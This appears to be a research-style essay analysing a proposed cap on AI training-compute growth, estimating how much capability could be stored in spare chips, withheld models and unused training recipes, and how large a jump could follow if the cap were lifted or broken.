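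The slowdown is consistent with the trend in sales. The capacity sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, during the rush after ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and old chips stay in service, the total stock will eventually grow at about that rate.

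Small differences in the growth rate matter a good deal after five years:

| Yearly growth of installed compute | Growth by year 5 | Allowance as a share of year-5 capacity | Days to use the allowance with 80% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 10.5× | 20% | 91 |
| 2.0× | 32× | 6.6% | 30 |
| 2.3× | 64× | 3.3% | 15 |
| 2.6× | 119× | 1.8% | 8 |
| 3.3× | 391× | 0.5% | 2 |

The growth in the last row would be hard to sustain for five years. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It estimates that spending growth of about 70% a year yields two- to threefold growth in computing capacity. The leading developers have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot go on for long. If two developers together held 20% of the world's compute and theirs grew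 by a third more each year than the total, they would have about 80% within five years.

A cap might also slow chip purchases. Developers buy chips partly for research, and a developer allowed to train only slightly larger models each year has less reason to expand its research clusters. Weaker models might bring in less revenue to spend on hardware. The rows for 2.0 and 2.3 are therefore more plausible under a cap than the most recent growth figures suggest.

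### A cap slower than hardware growth

One commenter on Cleo Nardo's post about the 0.2 OOMs target argued that a cap should let training compute grow slightly faster than hardware does. In the commenter's account, machine learning is moving from a small, stable share of the world's computing to a large, stable one, and its compute grows faster than computing in general during that transition. A cap set at the speed of hardware growth would stop the transition partway and leave a constant compute overhang, which someone could use to rush ahead of everyone who was complying. Removing all limits would eliminate the overhang but might bring dangerous capabilities too soon, so the commenter preferred a rate that slowed growth while still reducing the overhang gradually.

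A reply pointed out that Nardo's target already outpaced Moore's law, and the commenter agreed. But the target is slower than the growth of the whole installed stock of chips. If the stock grows 2.3-fold a year and the allowance grows 1.6-fold, the ratio of stock to allowance grows 1.44-fold a year and doubles about every 23 months. To meet the commenter's condition, a cap would have to allow growth of more than 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, nearly twice Nardo's figure.

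The gap would stop widening if growth in installed compute fell below 1.6-fold a year. This could happen if spending on chips levelled off, but the commenter also raised the possibility that advanced AI would speed up hardware growth by helping to design and make chips.

Another reply questioned whether avoiding an overhang should decide the matter. The compute needed for transformative AI might be close to what already exists, in which case preventing a few defectors from using spare hardware could be easier than hurriedly working out how to make very capable systems safe. This seems a fair reason to accept some overhang, but it depends on being able to stop the defectors, whose advantage grows every year that the chip stock grows faster than the allowance.

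### What developers use their chips for

Final training runs already use only a small part of developers' compute. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of training released models with three companies' spending on compute for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The companies spent the rest on experiments, generating synthetic data and other research, including models they never released.

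These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP probably differ somewhat. Experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations than one spent on a final run. The estimates also depend on uncertain rental prices and utilization rates.

Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final training runs still made up about a tenth of research compute, they used about 5% of the total. Anthropic, by contrast, spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

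For a developer as large as OpenAI, the example's allowance would begin at about 5% of capacity instead of 20%. If everything else in the example stayed the same, it would fall to 0.8% of capacity by year 5. A developer using 80% of its chips for training could then use up that year's allowance in about four days.

The split also affects how much a sudden large run would disrupt the business. Suppose that in year 5 half of the developer's chips serve customers and half do research. To put 80% on training, the developer would have to cut the capacity serving customers by at least 60%. With only the research half, it could still use up the allowance in about 24 days. Customers would notice nothing, but researchers would have to stop their experiments during that time.

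### Moving chips from serving to training

Training and inference can run on the same chips, but training needs faster connections between them. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and have to combine their results at every step, so a slow connection makes all of them wait. An inference request needs only a small group of chips, and separate groups can work independently. Chips scattered across many small sites may therefore work well for inference but be of little use for one large training run.

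Developers have been building larger data centers, and Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers have also learned to train across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centers, which it considered on trend, would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. That is roughly 30 to 2,000 times the whole year-5 allowance of about 10^28 FLOP.

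More chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely, because training steps happen one after another and each takes a minimum time. A developer can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text helps less and less. Epoch AI estimated that this limits training runs to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, assuming runs last two to nine months. A 15-day run would reach the limit at a smaller size. Still, the bottom of that range is nearly 300 times the year-5 allowance, so this limit is unlikely to stop the developer.

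Power is a much bigger obstacle to training on chips in storage than on chips already in use. With its supporting equipment and cooling, an H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, so 100,000 of them need 170 megawatts. Chips serving customers already have that supply, so moving them to training may raise the electricity bill but should not require a new power station. Stored chips first need a site and a grid connection, and Epoch AI estimates that arranging a large new power supply takes three to five years.

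Memory may matter more as hardware becomes better suited to inference. Training requires more memory per parameter than inference because chips must also store corrections to the parameters and other intermediate values. Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. Epoch AI estimates that the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than their combined computing capacity. Epoch AI also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A developer's ability to serve customers can therefore grow faster than its ability to train models.

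An inspector who only counted chips could badly overestimate how much training a stockpile could do. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024, but their combined peak speed was equal to that of only about 144,000 H100s. Chips that are weak for training can still help with reinforcement learning, because the model generates its attempts through inference.

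Engineers also need time to move data, install training software, test the connections and replace faulty parts. In May 2025 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported needing about three months to turn newly delivered hardware into a paid service, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI. Chips already in a data center should take less time to prepare. Even so, the example developer could easily spend longer preparing the run than the 15 days of computing.

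Some chips that run a developer's models are outside its control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, and Microsoft has also sold access to OpenAI's. Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to reassign these chips to research. Such chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. The chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models may equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

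OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, often for years at a time, so their stockpile consists mostly of contracts. A developer could add to its reserve by renting chips that someone else had bought. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If a cap lapsed, a rich developer could bid for some of the rest, but its rivals would bid too, and rental prices had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

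### The cost of holding chips

AI chips generally work for several years, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls their exact lifetime "a matter of controversy". It says many of the chips sold in 2023 or earlier are likely still in use.

The exact lifetime of chips makes little difference when the stock is growing fast. If installed compute grows 2.3-fold a year, about 57% of it is less than a year old and about 81% is less than two years old. Chips more than four years old make up under 4%, so the example developer could scrap all of them and lose little compute. Lifetime would matter far more if buying stopped, because failed chips would not be replaced.

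Chips lose economic value before they break. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so waiting a year to buy the same computing power saves about 23%. It also says that a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB200 in late 2025 bought about 1.8 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the older H100. Newer chips also use less electricity for the same work. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading supercomputers rose 34% a year. On that trend, a four-year-old chip needs about three times as much power as a new one for the same computation, so a data center operator with a fixed power supply might replace it.

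But a shortage can keep old chips valuable even while better ones are on sale. The rental price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, but prices for AI chips in general rose in 2026 as demand grew faster than supply.

Epoch AI uses a price of $25,000 for an H100. Renting one out for a year at $2 an hour would bring in about $17,500. A developer that bought the chip a year early and left it unused would lose that rent, plus nearly $6,000 that it could have saved by buying the same performance later. Taking a rented-out chip back from customers for 15 days would cost only $720 in rent. This rough comparison leaves out the costs of servers, buildings and electricity, and some customers who lose service may never return. But the difference is so large that a company has little reason to store chips it could use now and reassign later.

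Developers currently have plenty of paying work for their chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer can therefore build up a large reserve of chips even if it never expects the cap to end, or hasn't considered whether it will. Revenue from customers covers the cost of the chips, and the option to train on them costs almost nothing extra. If demand weakened, the developer would have to decide whether the reserve was worth paying for.

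### Buying before export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, which gave Chinese companies a reason to buy before each new limit. Nvidia designed chips to comply with the rules of the time. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia could legally sell these chips in China from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025, and they made up about 15% of its sales during those periods.

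The chips in the first period were the A800 and the H800. Epoch AI's estimates total about 237,000 of them by the end of 2023, worth about $5 billion and equivalent to about 155,000 H100s. Sales of the H800 rose from about 7,400 in the first quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, the last full quarter before the October restrictions.

H800 sales grew by 76% between the second and third quarters, which could reflect a rush to beat the deadline. But the H800 was a new product, and sales of the ordinary H100 grew by 72% over the same period, while A800 sales hardly changed. H20 sales then rose in every quarter of 2024, from about 139,000 to 325,000, which could also reflect either stockpiling or ordinary demand. These figures are estimates based largely on revenue, and quarterly totals would hide a rush that lasted only a few weeks. They show that Chinese companies acquired a lot of hardware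 while they could, but not how much of it they bought ahead of need.

Some evidence suggests that the chips stayed useful. To estimate the cost of models released as late as 2025, Denain and Wu assumed that MiniMax and Z.ai trained them on H800s. If that is right, developers in China were still training new models on these chips about two years after October 2023, when Nvidia could no longer sell them there.

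Chips also pile up between the factory and the data center. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but only 12 to 16 million of these were running. The gap of 4 to 8 million is based on an assumed delay of one or two quarters between sale and use, not a count of chips in warehouses. Some of it may also be an accounting effect, because Nvidia can record a sale to a server manufacturer before the final customer receives the chips.

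Power shortages could make this inventory grow. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on larger systems, and the leading system in their 2030 projection would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. A developer short of power might be left with idle chips it had meant to use at once. These chips would count as stored capability, but the developer could put them to use only as fast as it could connect them to power.

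Unlike export controls, a growth cap restricts the use of chips for training but not their purchase, so by itself it gives nobody a deadline to buy. Developers might still rush to buy if they expected the government to limit chip ownership later, once the spare hardware became obvious. Those with customers waiting could buy early at little cost, since renting out the chips would bring in more than the chips lost in value.

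## Training recipes refined but not yet used at full scale

A developer that finds a better training recipe can keep it until it has the compute for a large run. The recipe takes up no space, needs no electricity and does not wear out. Under the example rule, runs up to 10^25 FLOP do not count toward the developer's training allowance, so it can do almost all the work of finding a better recipe without using any of that allowance.

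Better recipes also account for most of the progress that continues under the cap. In the example, effective compute grows 4.8-fold a year, or 0.68 orders of magnitude, and recipes contribute 0.48 orders of magnitude, about 70% of the total. Without the cap, training compute would grow fivefold a year and recipes would contribute about 40%. Developers use most of these gains as they find them, so only part of the progress in recipes is stored capability.

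### Improving a recipe with small runs

Researchers test changes on small models and predict how they would affect a large one, because a full-scale run uses too much compute to be an experiment. In the example, it would use up a year's allowance, and the developer would learn only how one combination of choices turned out.

Suppose someone proposes a new way of connecting the layers of a model. Researchers train several small models of increasing size with the existing recipe, then train them again with the change and keep everything else the same. For each model they record the loss, which is its error in predicting text it has not seen. They then fit a scaling law to the results, usually a curve of the form

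loss = E + k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and E is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The researchers choose k and a to fit the measurements. The exponent a determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

In an invented example, the existing recipe gives a loss 0.80 above E at 10^21 FLOP, and the exponent a is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this excess by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so it falls to 0.57 at 10^22 FLOP and 0.40 at 10^23. With the change, the researchers measure 0.75, 0.53 and 0.38. The existing recipe would need about 1.5 times as much compute to match those results, so the change makes training 1.5 times as efficient. Both curves fall at the same rate, so the predicted gain at 10^27 FLOP is also 1.5-fold. The three test runs together use about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a nine-thousandth of the year-0 allowance.

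Researchers also have to work out which settings suit the large model. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and a value that suits a small model can make a large one unstable. Researchers can measure how the best value shifts across several small models and extend the trend, or use a method such as maximal update parametrization, which rescales the parameters' starting values and step sizes so that roughly the same settings work at every size. Before the main run, they usually try the complete recipe on the largest model they can spare the compute for, because improvements that work separately may interfere with each other.

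The experiments used to plan a training run can take far less compute than the run itself. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the scaling-law experiments for Llama 3 took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about one six-hundredth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Researchers can predict a model's loss more reliably than its abilities. A recipe that lowers the loss by the expected amount might still produce a model that is worse than hoped at writing software. Post-training is harder to plan from tests on small models, because it aims to improve performance on particular tasks, and small models may fail those tasks completely.

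### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how much compute this kind of research needs. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they were built on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and, where the paper described the chips, recorded their combined speed.

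The amount of compute used in experiments varied enormously between innovations. The experiments for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Those for a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the most of any innovation. Nine innovations needed a negligible amount. Most of these were faster ways to carry out the same calculation, so researchers could check that the result was as good without training a whole model.

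The study considers two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap would limit how many operations a developer or researcher may use in a given period, such as 10^21 a month. A hardware cap would limit the combined speed of the chips they may own, for example to the speed of five H100s. Barnett compared the innovations with caps of different sizes and found that about half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100s.

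Counting the entries in the catalogue gives a fuller picture of the FLOP caps:

| Most compute allowed for developing one innovation | Innovations that fit, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 (39%) |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 (50%) |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 (67%) |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 (81%) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 (100%) |

The example rule's exemption for a single run is about 26 times the total compute used in the experiments for any one of the 36 innovations, so a developer could have run the published experiments for all 36 without using any of its allowance.

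A hardware cap would have stopped a different set of innovations. Barnett found chip speeds for 23 of the 36 innovations, and nearly all of those that needed more than eight H100s were methods for spreading training across many chips. One of them, ZeRO, used a negligible number of operations but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. The most demanding innovation needed the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s. The example developer starts with about 400,000, which is more than enough for either.

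These figures leave out a lot of research. Papers often omit failed experiments and early explorations. Many innovations also needed later tests at larger scale, which the original papers do not include. Barnett could not count unpublished work inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not study post-training. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of compute, and with less they might have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

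Under the example rule, even a large undercount of the compute used to develop innovations would make little difference at first. If every innovation had really taken ten times as much compute, a cap of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed half of them instead of two-thirds. The innovation that needed the most compute would still have used less than half the exemption for a single run.

The exemption could become more restrictive over time. For innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The study's projected median for 2028 is 10^24 FLOP, which would reach 10^25 around the middle of 2030 at the same growth rate. A developer could still divide the work into several exempt runs, but the individual experiments might be too small to be informative.

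### Whether small-scale gains carry over

Some gains found in small experiments have survived large increases in scale. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a transformer, with about a million times the compute used in the original transformer experiments. The model also uses rotary position embedding, a way of representing the order of tokens, which its inventors had tested with about 10^20 FLOP. But Barnett's catalogue covers only innovations that leading models had already adopted, so it leaves out any that worked on small models and then failed on large ones. The catalogue is evidence that gains can carry over to larger models, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

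Developers seem to rely on larger tests than the first small experiment. The catalogue includes a 2022 study of training with 8-bit numbers that used 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A 2023 study tested 8-bit training with about 20 times as much compute, and DeepSeek then used it for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek also ran its own test of "fill-in-the-middle" training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage, using 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the original study of the method. Even these larger tests would be far below the exemption in the example rule.

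A small difference in the exponent of a scaling law can reverse a result. In the invented example above, the new recipe gave a 1.5-fold gain at 10^21 FLOP. If its exponent were actually 0.14 instead of 0.15, the gain would disappear by about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 10^27 FLOP the new recipe would need about 1.7 times as much compute as the old one.

Other changes help more as compute grows. A change with an exponent of 0.16 might give no gain at 10^21 FLOP and a 2.5-fold gain at 10^27. At 10^22 FLOP it would lower the excess loss by only about 2%, so researchers working with small models could easily discard it. The transformer is the best-known example. Its advantage over the older recurrent networks grew as models became larger and texts longer.

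Under the example rule, the full run is 100 times the size of the largest exempt experiment in year 0 and about 1,000 times its size by year 5. Researchers would have to extrapolate their curves further every year, with more room for error. The main run would give them one good check a year, but it would test all the changes together, so they might not know which ones had helped.

### Which gains are stored

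A developer that uses each improvement in its next large run keeps few unused improvements in reserve. A recipe discovered just after the yearly run starts can't be used at full scale for almost a year. If recipes improve steadily by a factor of 3 a year, the newest recipe is on average about 1.7 times as efficient as the one used in the latest large model, rising to 3 times just before the next run. The developer uses up this reserve each year, so it does not keep growing. The developer can apply many post-training improvements immediately to an existing model in an exempt run.

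The developer could also hold recipes back on purpose. If it trained its year-1 and year-2 models with its year-0 recipe, then used all its improvements in year 3, effective compute would jump from 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in year 2 to 111 × 10^27 in year 3, an increase of about 43 times instead of 4.8. But its year-1 model would have had a third of the effective compute it could have had, and its year-2 model a ninth. By year 3 the developer would be no further ahead than if it had used each recipe when it was ready.

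This makes deliberately storing recipes unattractive to a company with competitors. If it wanted to hide its progress, it could train the best model possible and use it internally without releasing it.

Recipes that help more at sizes the cap does not yet permit are a harder problem. The developer cannot get the full benefit from them, and they can accumulate for as long as the cap lasts. In year 5 the example developer could use 80% of its chips for a run about 25 times its allowance. At that size, the efficiency of the recipe with an exponent of 0.16, relative to the old recipe, would be about 24% higher than in the permitted run. That is a small addition to a 25-fold increase in compute, though several such recipes might add up.

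Methods for training across more chips or more sites could matter more. The example developer can finish its year-5 run in 15 days, so it has little immediate need for software to coordinate a run 25 times as large. It could still develop that software, since Barnett found that such innovations often use negligible compute. Having the software ready would shorten the preparation for a large run if the cap ended.

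### How fast recipes improve

The example's factor of 3 comes from a historical estimate. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), studied how the compute needed for a given performance had fallen over time, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* rounds their result to about threefold a year. *The Closing Window*, by contrast, reports estimates between 3 and 60. The share of progress that a growth cap leaves untouched depends heavily on which of these is right:

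| Yearly gain in recipe efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute under the cap | Share of that growth from recipes, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.4× | 46% |
| 3× | 4.8× | 70% |
| 10× | 16× | 83% |
| 60× | 96× | 90% |

The estimates differ partly because some measure how much less compute the leading developer needs to match its own earlier model, while others measure how much less compute any developer needs to match last year's best model. The second kind measures catch-up, which is likely to be faster because followers can benefit from leaders' work, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes. A follower might therefore cut the compute it needs 60-fold in a year without discovering anything that would help the leader train a better model.

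The estimated gain from a recipe also depends on the test used. Pre-training loss leaves out most of the benefit of post-training, which may greatly raise scores in mathematics or programming. Benchmarks include that benefit, but scores may also rise because the model has practised that kind of question, without any general improvement. Estimates also vary with model size, since the same change can be worth 1.2 times the compute at one scale and 2.5 times at another.

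The slower measure is the right starting point for the example developer, which is near the frontier. The faster measure is more relevant to how soon others could reach a capability the cap was supposed to delay.

Estimates could improve if developers published comparable results. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how the perplexity of its pre-trained models, another way of expressing their loss, had improved, and urged other companies to do the same. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Outsiders would also need to know each model's training compute to tell a better recipe from a bigger run.

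### AI systems that do AI research

An AI system can propose a change to a recipe, write the code to test it, start the small runs and analyze the results. Since the system runs on exempt inference, a developer could speed up the process without using any training allowance, as long as each test stayed within the exemption.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that this is already happening. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between 12 August and 29 October, its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

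METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of it came from the use of AI, a number METR considered very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

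A rough calculation suggests that a cap could slow progress less than in the original example if better recipes explain the acceleration. This assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises scores by the same amount, and that before the acceleration Anthropic's compute was growing fivefold a year and its recipes were improving threefold. Its effective compute would then have grown by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year before the acceleration and 2.2 after it. If growth in training compute stayed the same, recipes would now have to improve about 34-fold a year, or about 12-fold at the bottom of METR's confidence interval. With recipes improving 34-fold, capping compute growth at 1.6-fold a year would reduce yearly progress in orders of magnitude by only about 22%, compared with 40% in the original example.

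That factor of 34 is extrapolated from one company's benchmark scores, and there are good reasons to doubt it. METR warned that the index measures tasks with easily checked answers and might exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

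Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the secrecy has some value for safety, but it would also make it hard for regulators to tell how many training recipes the company held in reserve.

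Anthropic's unreleased models appear to have contributed to the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered these reports very weak evidence because they came from informal polls and because an individual's productivity is not the same as a company's progress.

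Faster coding in particular may do less for research than it seems to. Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold when METR (2026) examined the question in July. That increase alone doesn't show how much faster research is going, because METR showed that it could have two quite different explanations. Writing code might have become only moderately faster, with the extra code still very useful. Or it might have become at least 23 times faster, with researchers producing only eight times as much code because they had moved on to other work that was holding them back.

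Choosing what to work on still seems to need people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but has large gaps in judgment about which goals to pursue. McCandlish read METR's report as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR was told that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting human researchers, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

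In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy.

### How far experiments limit automated research

AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. Suppose a project spends half its time running experiments and half on everything else. If AI made everything else ten times faster, the whole project would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the pace would only double unless the researchers also ran fewer or quicker experiments.

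Some evidence suggests that the need for experiments constrains progress. OpenAI has used most of its research compute for experiments, and the compute behind published innovations has been growing 2.5-fold a year. However, METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that experiment compute, training compute, data or a shortage of algorithmic improvements would seriously hold back progress in the following 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

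A growth cap on training compute would probably loosen this constraint at first, because it would leave more of the developer's chips free for research. If it served no customers, the example developer could run up to 400 experiments of 10^25 FLOP outside its allowance in year 0, and about 31,000 in year 5, when its chips could perform 322 × 10^27 FLOP in total and the allowance would take up only 10.5 × 10^27. Automated researchers could use far more experiments than a human staff could design and supervise.

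But none of those experiments could exceed 10^25 FLOP without using allowance. More small runs help test more ideas and measure small gains accurately, but they cannot replace a test at the size where a problem first appears. Ten times as many experiments would therefore probably produce much less than ten times as much progress. Over several years, the size of the permitted experiments may limit automated research more than their number.

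Developers also seem unlikely to run out of better recipes to discover soon. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could eventually raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. The paper compares the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning with an assumed 10^29 FLOP for a future model, which suggests room for five orders of magnitude. It adds another four to ten because the brain itself learns inefficiently.

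Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the comparison with the brain is speculative. But the estimate would have to be very far off to matter within five years. An improvement of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years at threefold a year, or about eight years at 34-fold a year if developers could keep up that pace as the easier improvements ran out.

### Anthropic's delayed pre-training run

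Anthropic, for example, continued its research while it delayed a large training run. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

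Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in the notes to the essay that this research would make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. Anthropic also reassigned some of the people who might have done it. Mynavi News reports that dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, had moved to safety and related work, and that the company was transferring more than 100 others.

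In the example, recipes improve threefold a year, so six weeks of research would make a recipe about 14% more efficient. Without a cap, that gain equals about two and a half weeks of ordinary progress in effective compute at the example's growth rates, so a six-week delay would set the developer back by about three and a half weeks. If recipes were improving 34-fold a year, the research would recover about four of the six weeks. Moving researchers to other work would reduce the time recovered. Anthropic could also recover more time by giving the January run more compute than it had planned to use in November, but a growth cap might prevent this.

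A six-week delay is short, but Amodei called it substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic delayed a run it wanted to do, and its recipes improved in the meantime because it had no reason to stop the research. It does not appear to have been storing recipes for later. A growth cap could likewise leave improved recipes unused across the industry, even if every developer would rather use its newest recipe at once.

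Outsiders can hardly measure what Anthropic gained or lost. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that a 26 October filing to investors had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", but objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. The small experiments that continued are even harder to observe, because each one uses little compute and looks much like any other job in a data center.

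## How large a burst the three stores could produce

A developer can release a withheld model at any time. But it needs a large training run to benefit from an unused recipe, and it can train on its spare chips only if its allowance grows or it breaks the cap. The size of the possible burst therefore depends on how much training the cap allows and whether developers obey it, as well as on the stores.

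| Store | The cap holds | The cap is lifted or loosened | A developer breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld models | Release at any time | Release at any time, until a larger run overtakes them | Release at any time |
| Unused recipes | Use in the next permitted run, if they work at that size | Use in a much larger run, along with recipes that only pay off at that size | Use in the illegal run |
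| Spare chips | Run experiments and inference | Train on most of the fleet | Train on as many chips as the developer can hide |

While the cap holds, competition probably limits the jump from releasing withheld models to about fivefold in effective compute. A developer that had left two years of recipe gains unused could add a factor of 9 by using them in its next permitted run, though it would have gone without them in the meantime. Spare chips help only indirectly, by letting developers test new recipes and run existing models for longer on each problem.

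Breaking the cap takes a smaller share of the chips each year. To double its training compute in year 0, the developer in the example would have to secretly divert 20% of its capacity. By year 5 it would have to divert only 3.3%, and diverting 10% would give it about three times its allowance.

A government could also loosen the cap without repealing it. If it raised the year-5 allowance tenfold, the developer could use all of it in about five months with 80% of its chips. After a tenfold increase in year 0, the developer would have needed two years to use the allowance, even with all of its chips. The same increase therefore has a much faster effect after five years of buying chips.

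### A cap lifted after year 5

Suppose a government repeals the cap at the end of year 5 without warning. If the developer puts 80% of its chips on one training run for a year, the run uses about 257 × 10^27 FLOP, or 24.5 times the year-5 allowance. Suppose also that its latest large model used a recipe from year 3. Two years of unused gains at threefold a year add a factor of 9, so the new run has

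24.5 × 9 ≈ 220

times the effective compute of the latest model. Under the cap, effective compute grows 4.8-fold a year. The jump is therefore equal to

log(220) / log(4.8) ≈ 3.4 years

of growth under the cap.

The factor of 9 is the weaker part of this estimate, because a developer with competitors has little reason to leave a good recipe unused for two years. If the developer used each new recipe in its next yearly run, the average backlog would be a factor of 1.7, and the whole jump would be about 42-fold.

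Holding recipes back also makes the jump larger only by lowering the starting point. With the old recipe, the year-5 model has an effective compute of 283 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 2,550 × 10^27. The new run reaches about 62,600 × 10^27 either way. That is 24.5 times the effective compute of the best model the cap would have allowed in year 5, or two years' growth.

The run takes a year, and effective compute would have grown 4.8-fold in that time under the cap anyway. When the run ends, the developer has only about 5 times the effective compute it would have had under the cap, a lead of roughly one year. If it added new chips to the run as they arrived, the lead would be closer to 8-fold. Its hardware would then determine the growth rate, and effective compute would grow about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold.

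A developer with the same chips and no cap could also have used 257 × 10^27 FLOP for a year-long run at that point. The cap would have kept the capped developer's models smaller for five years, but it would reduce the size of later runs only if it had led the developer to buy fewer chips. If the cap had slowed the growth of the developer's fleet from 2.3-fold to 2.0-fold a year, the fleet in year 5 would be half the size it would otherwise have been. With growth back at 2.3-fold a year, the developer would need about ten months to double the fleet and reach the size it would have had in year 5 without the slowdown.

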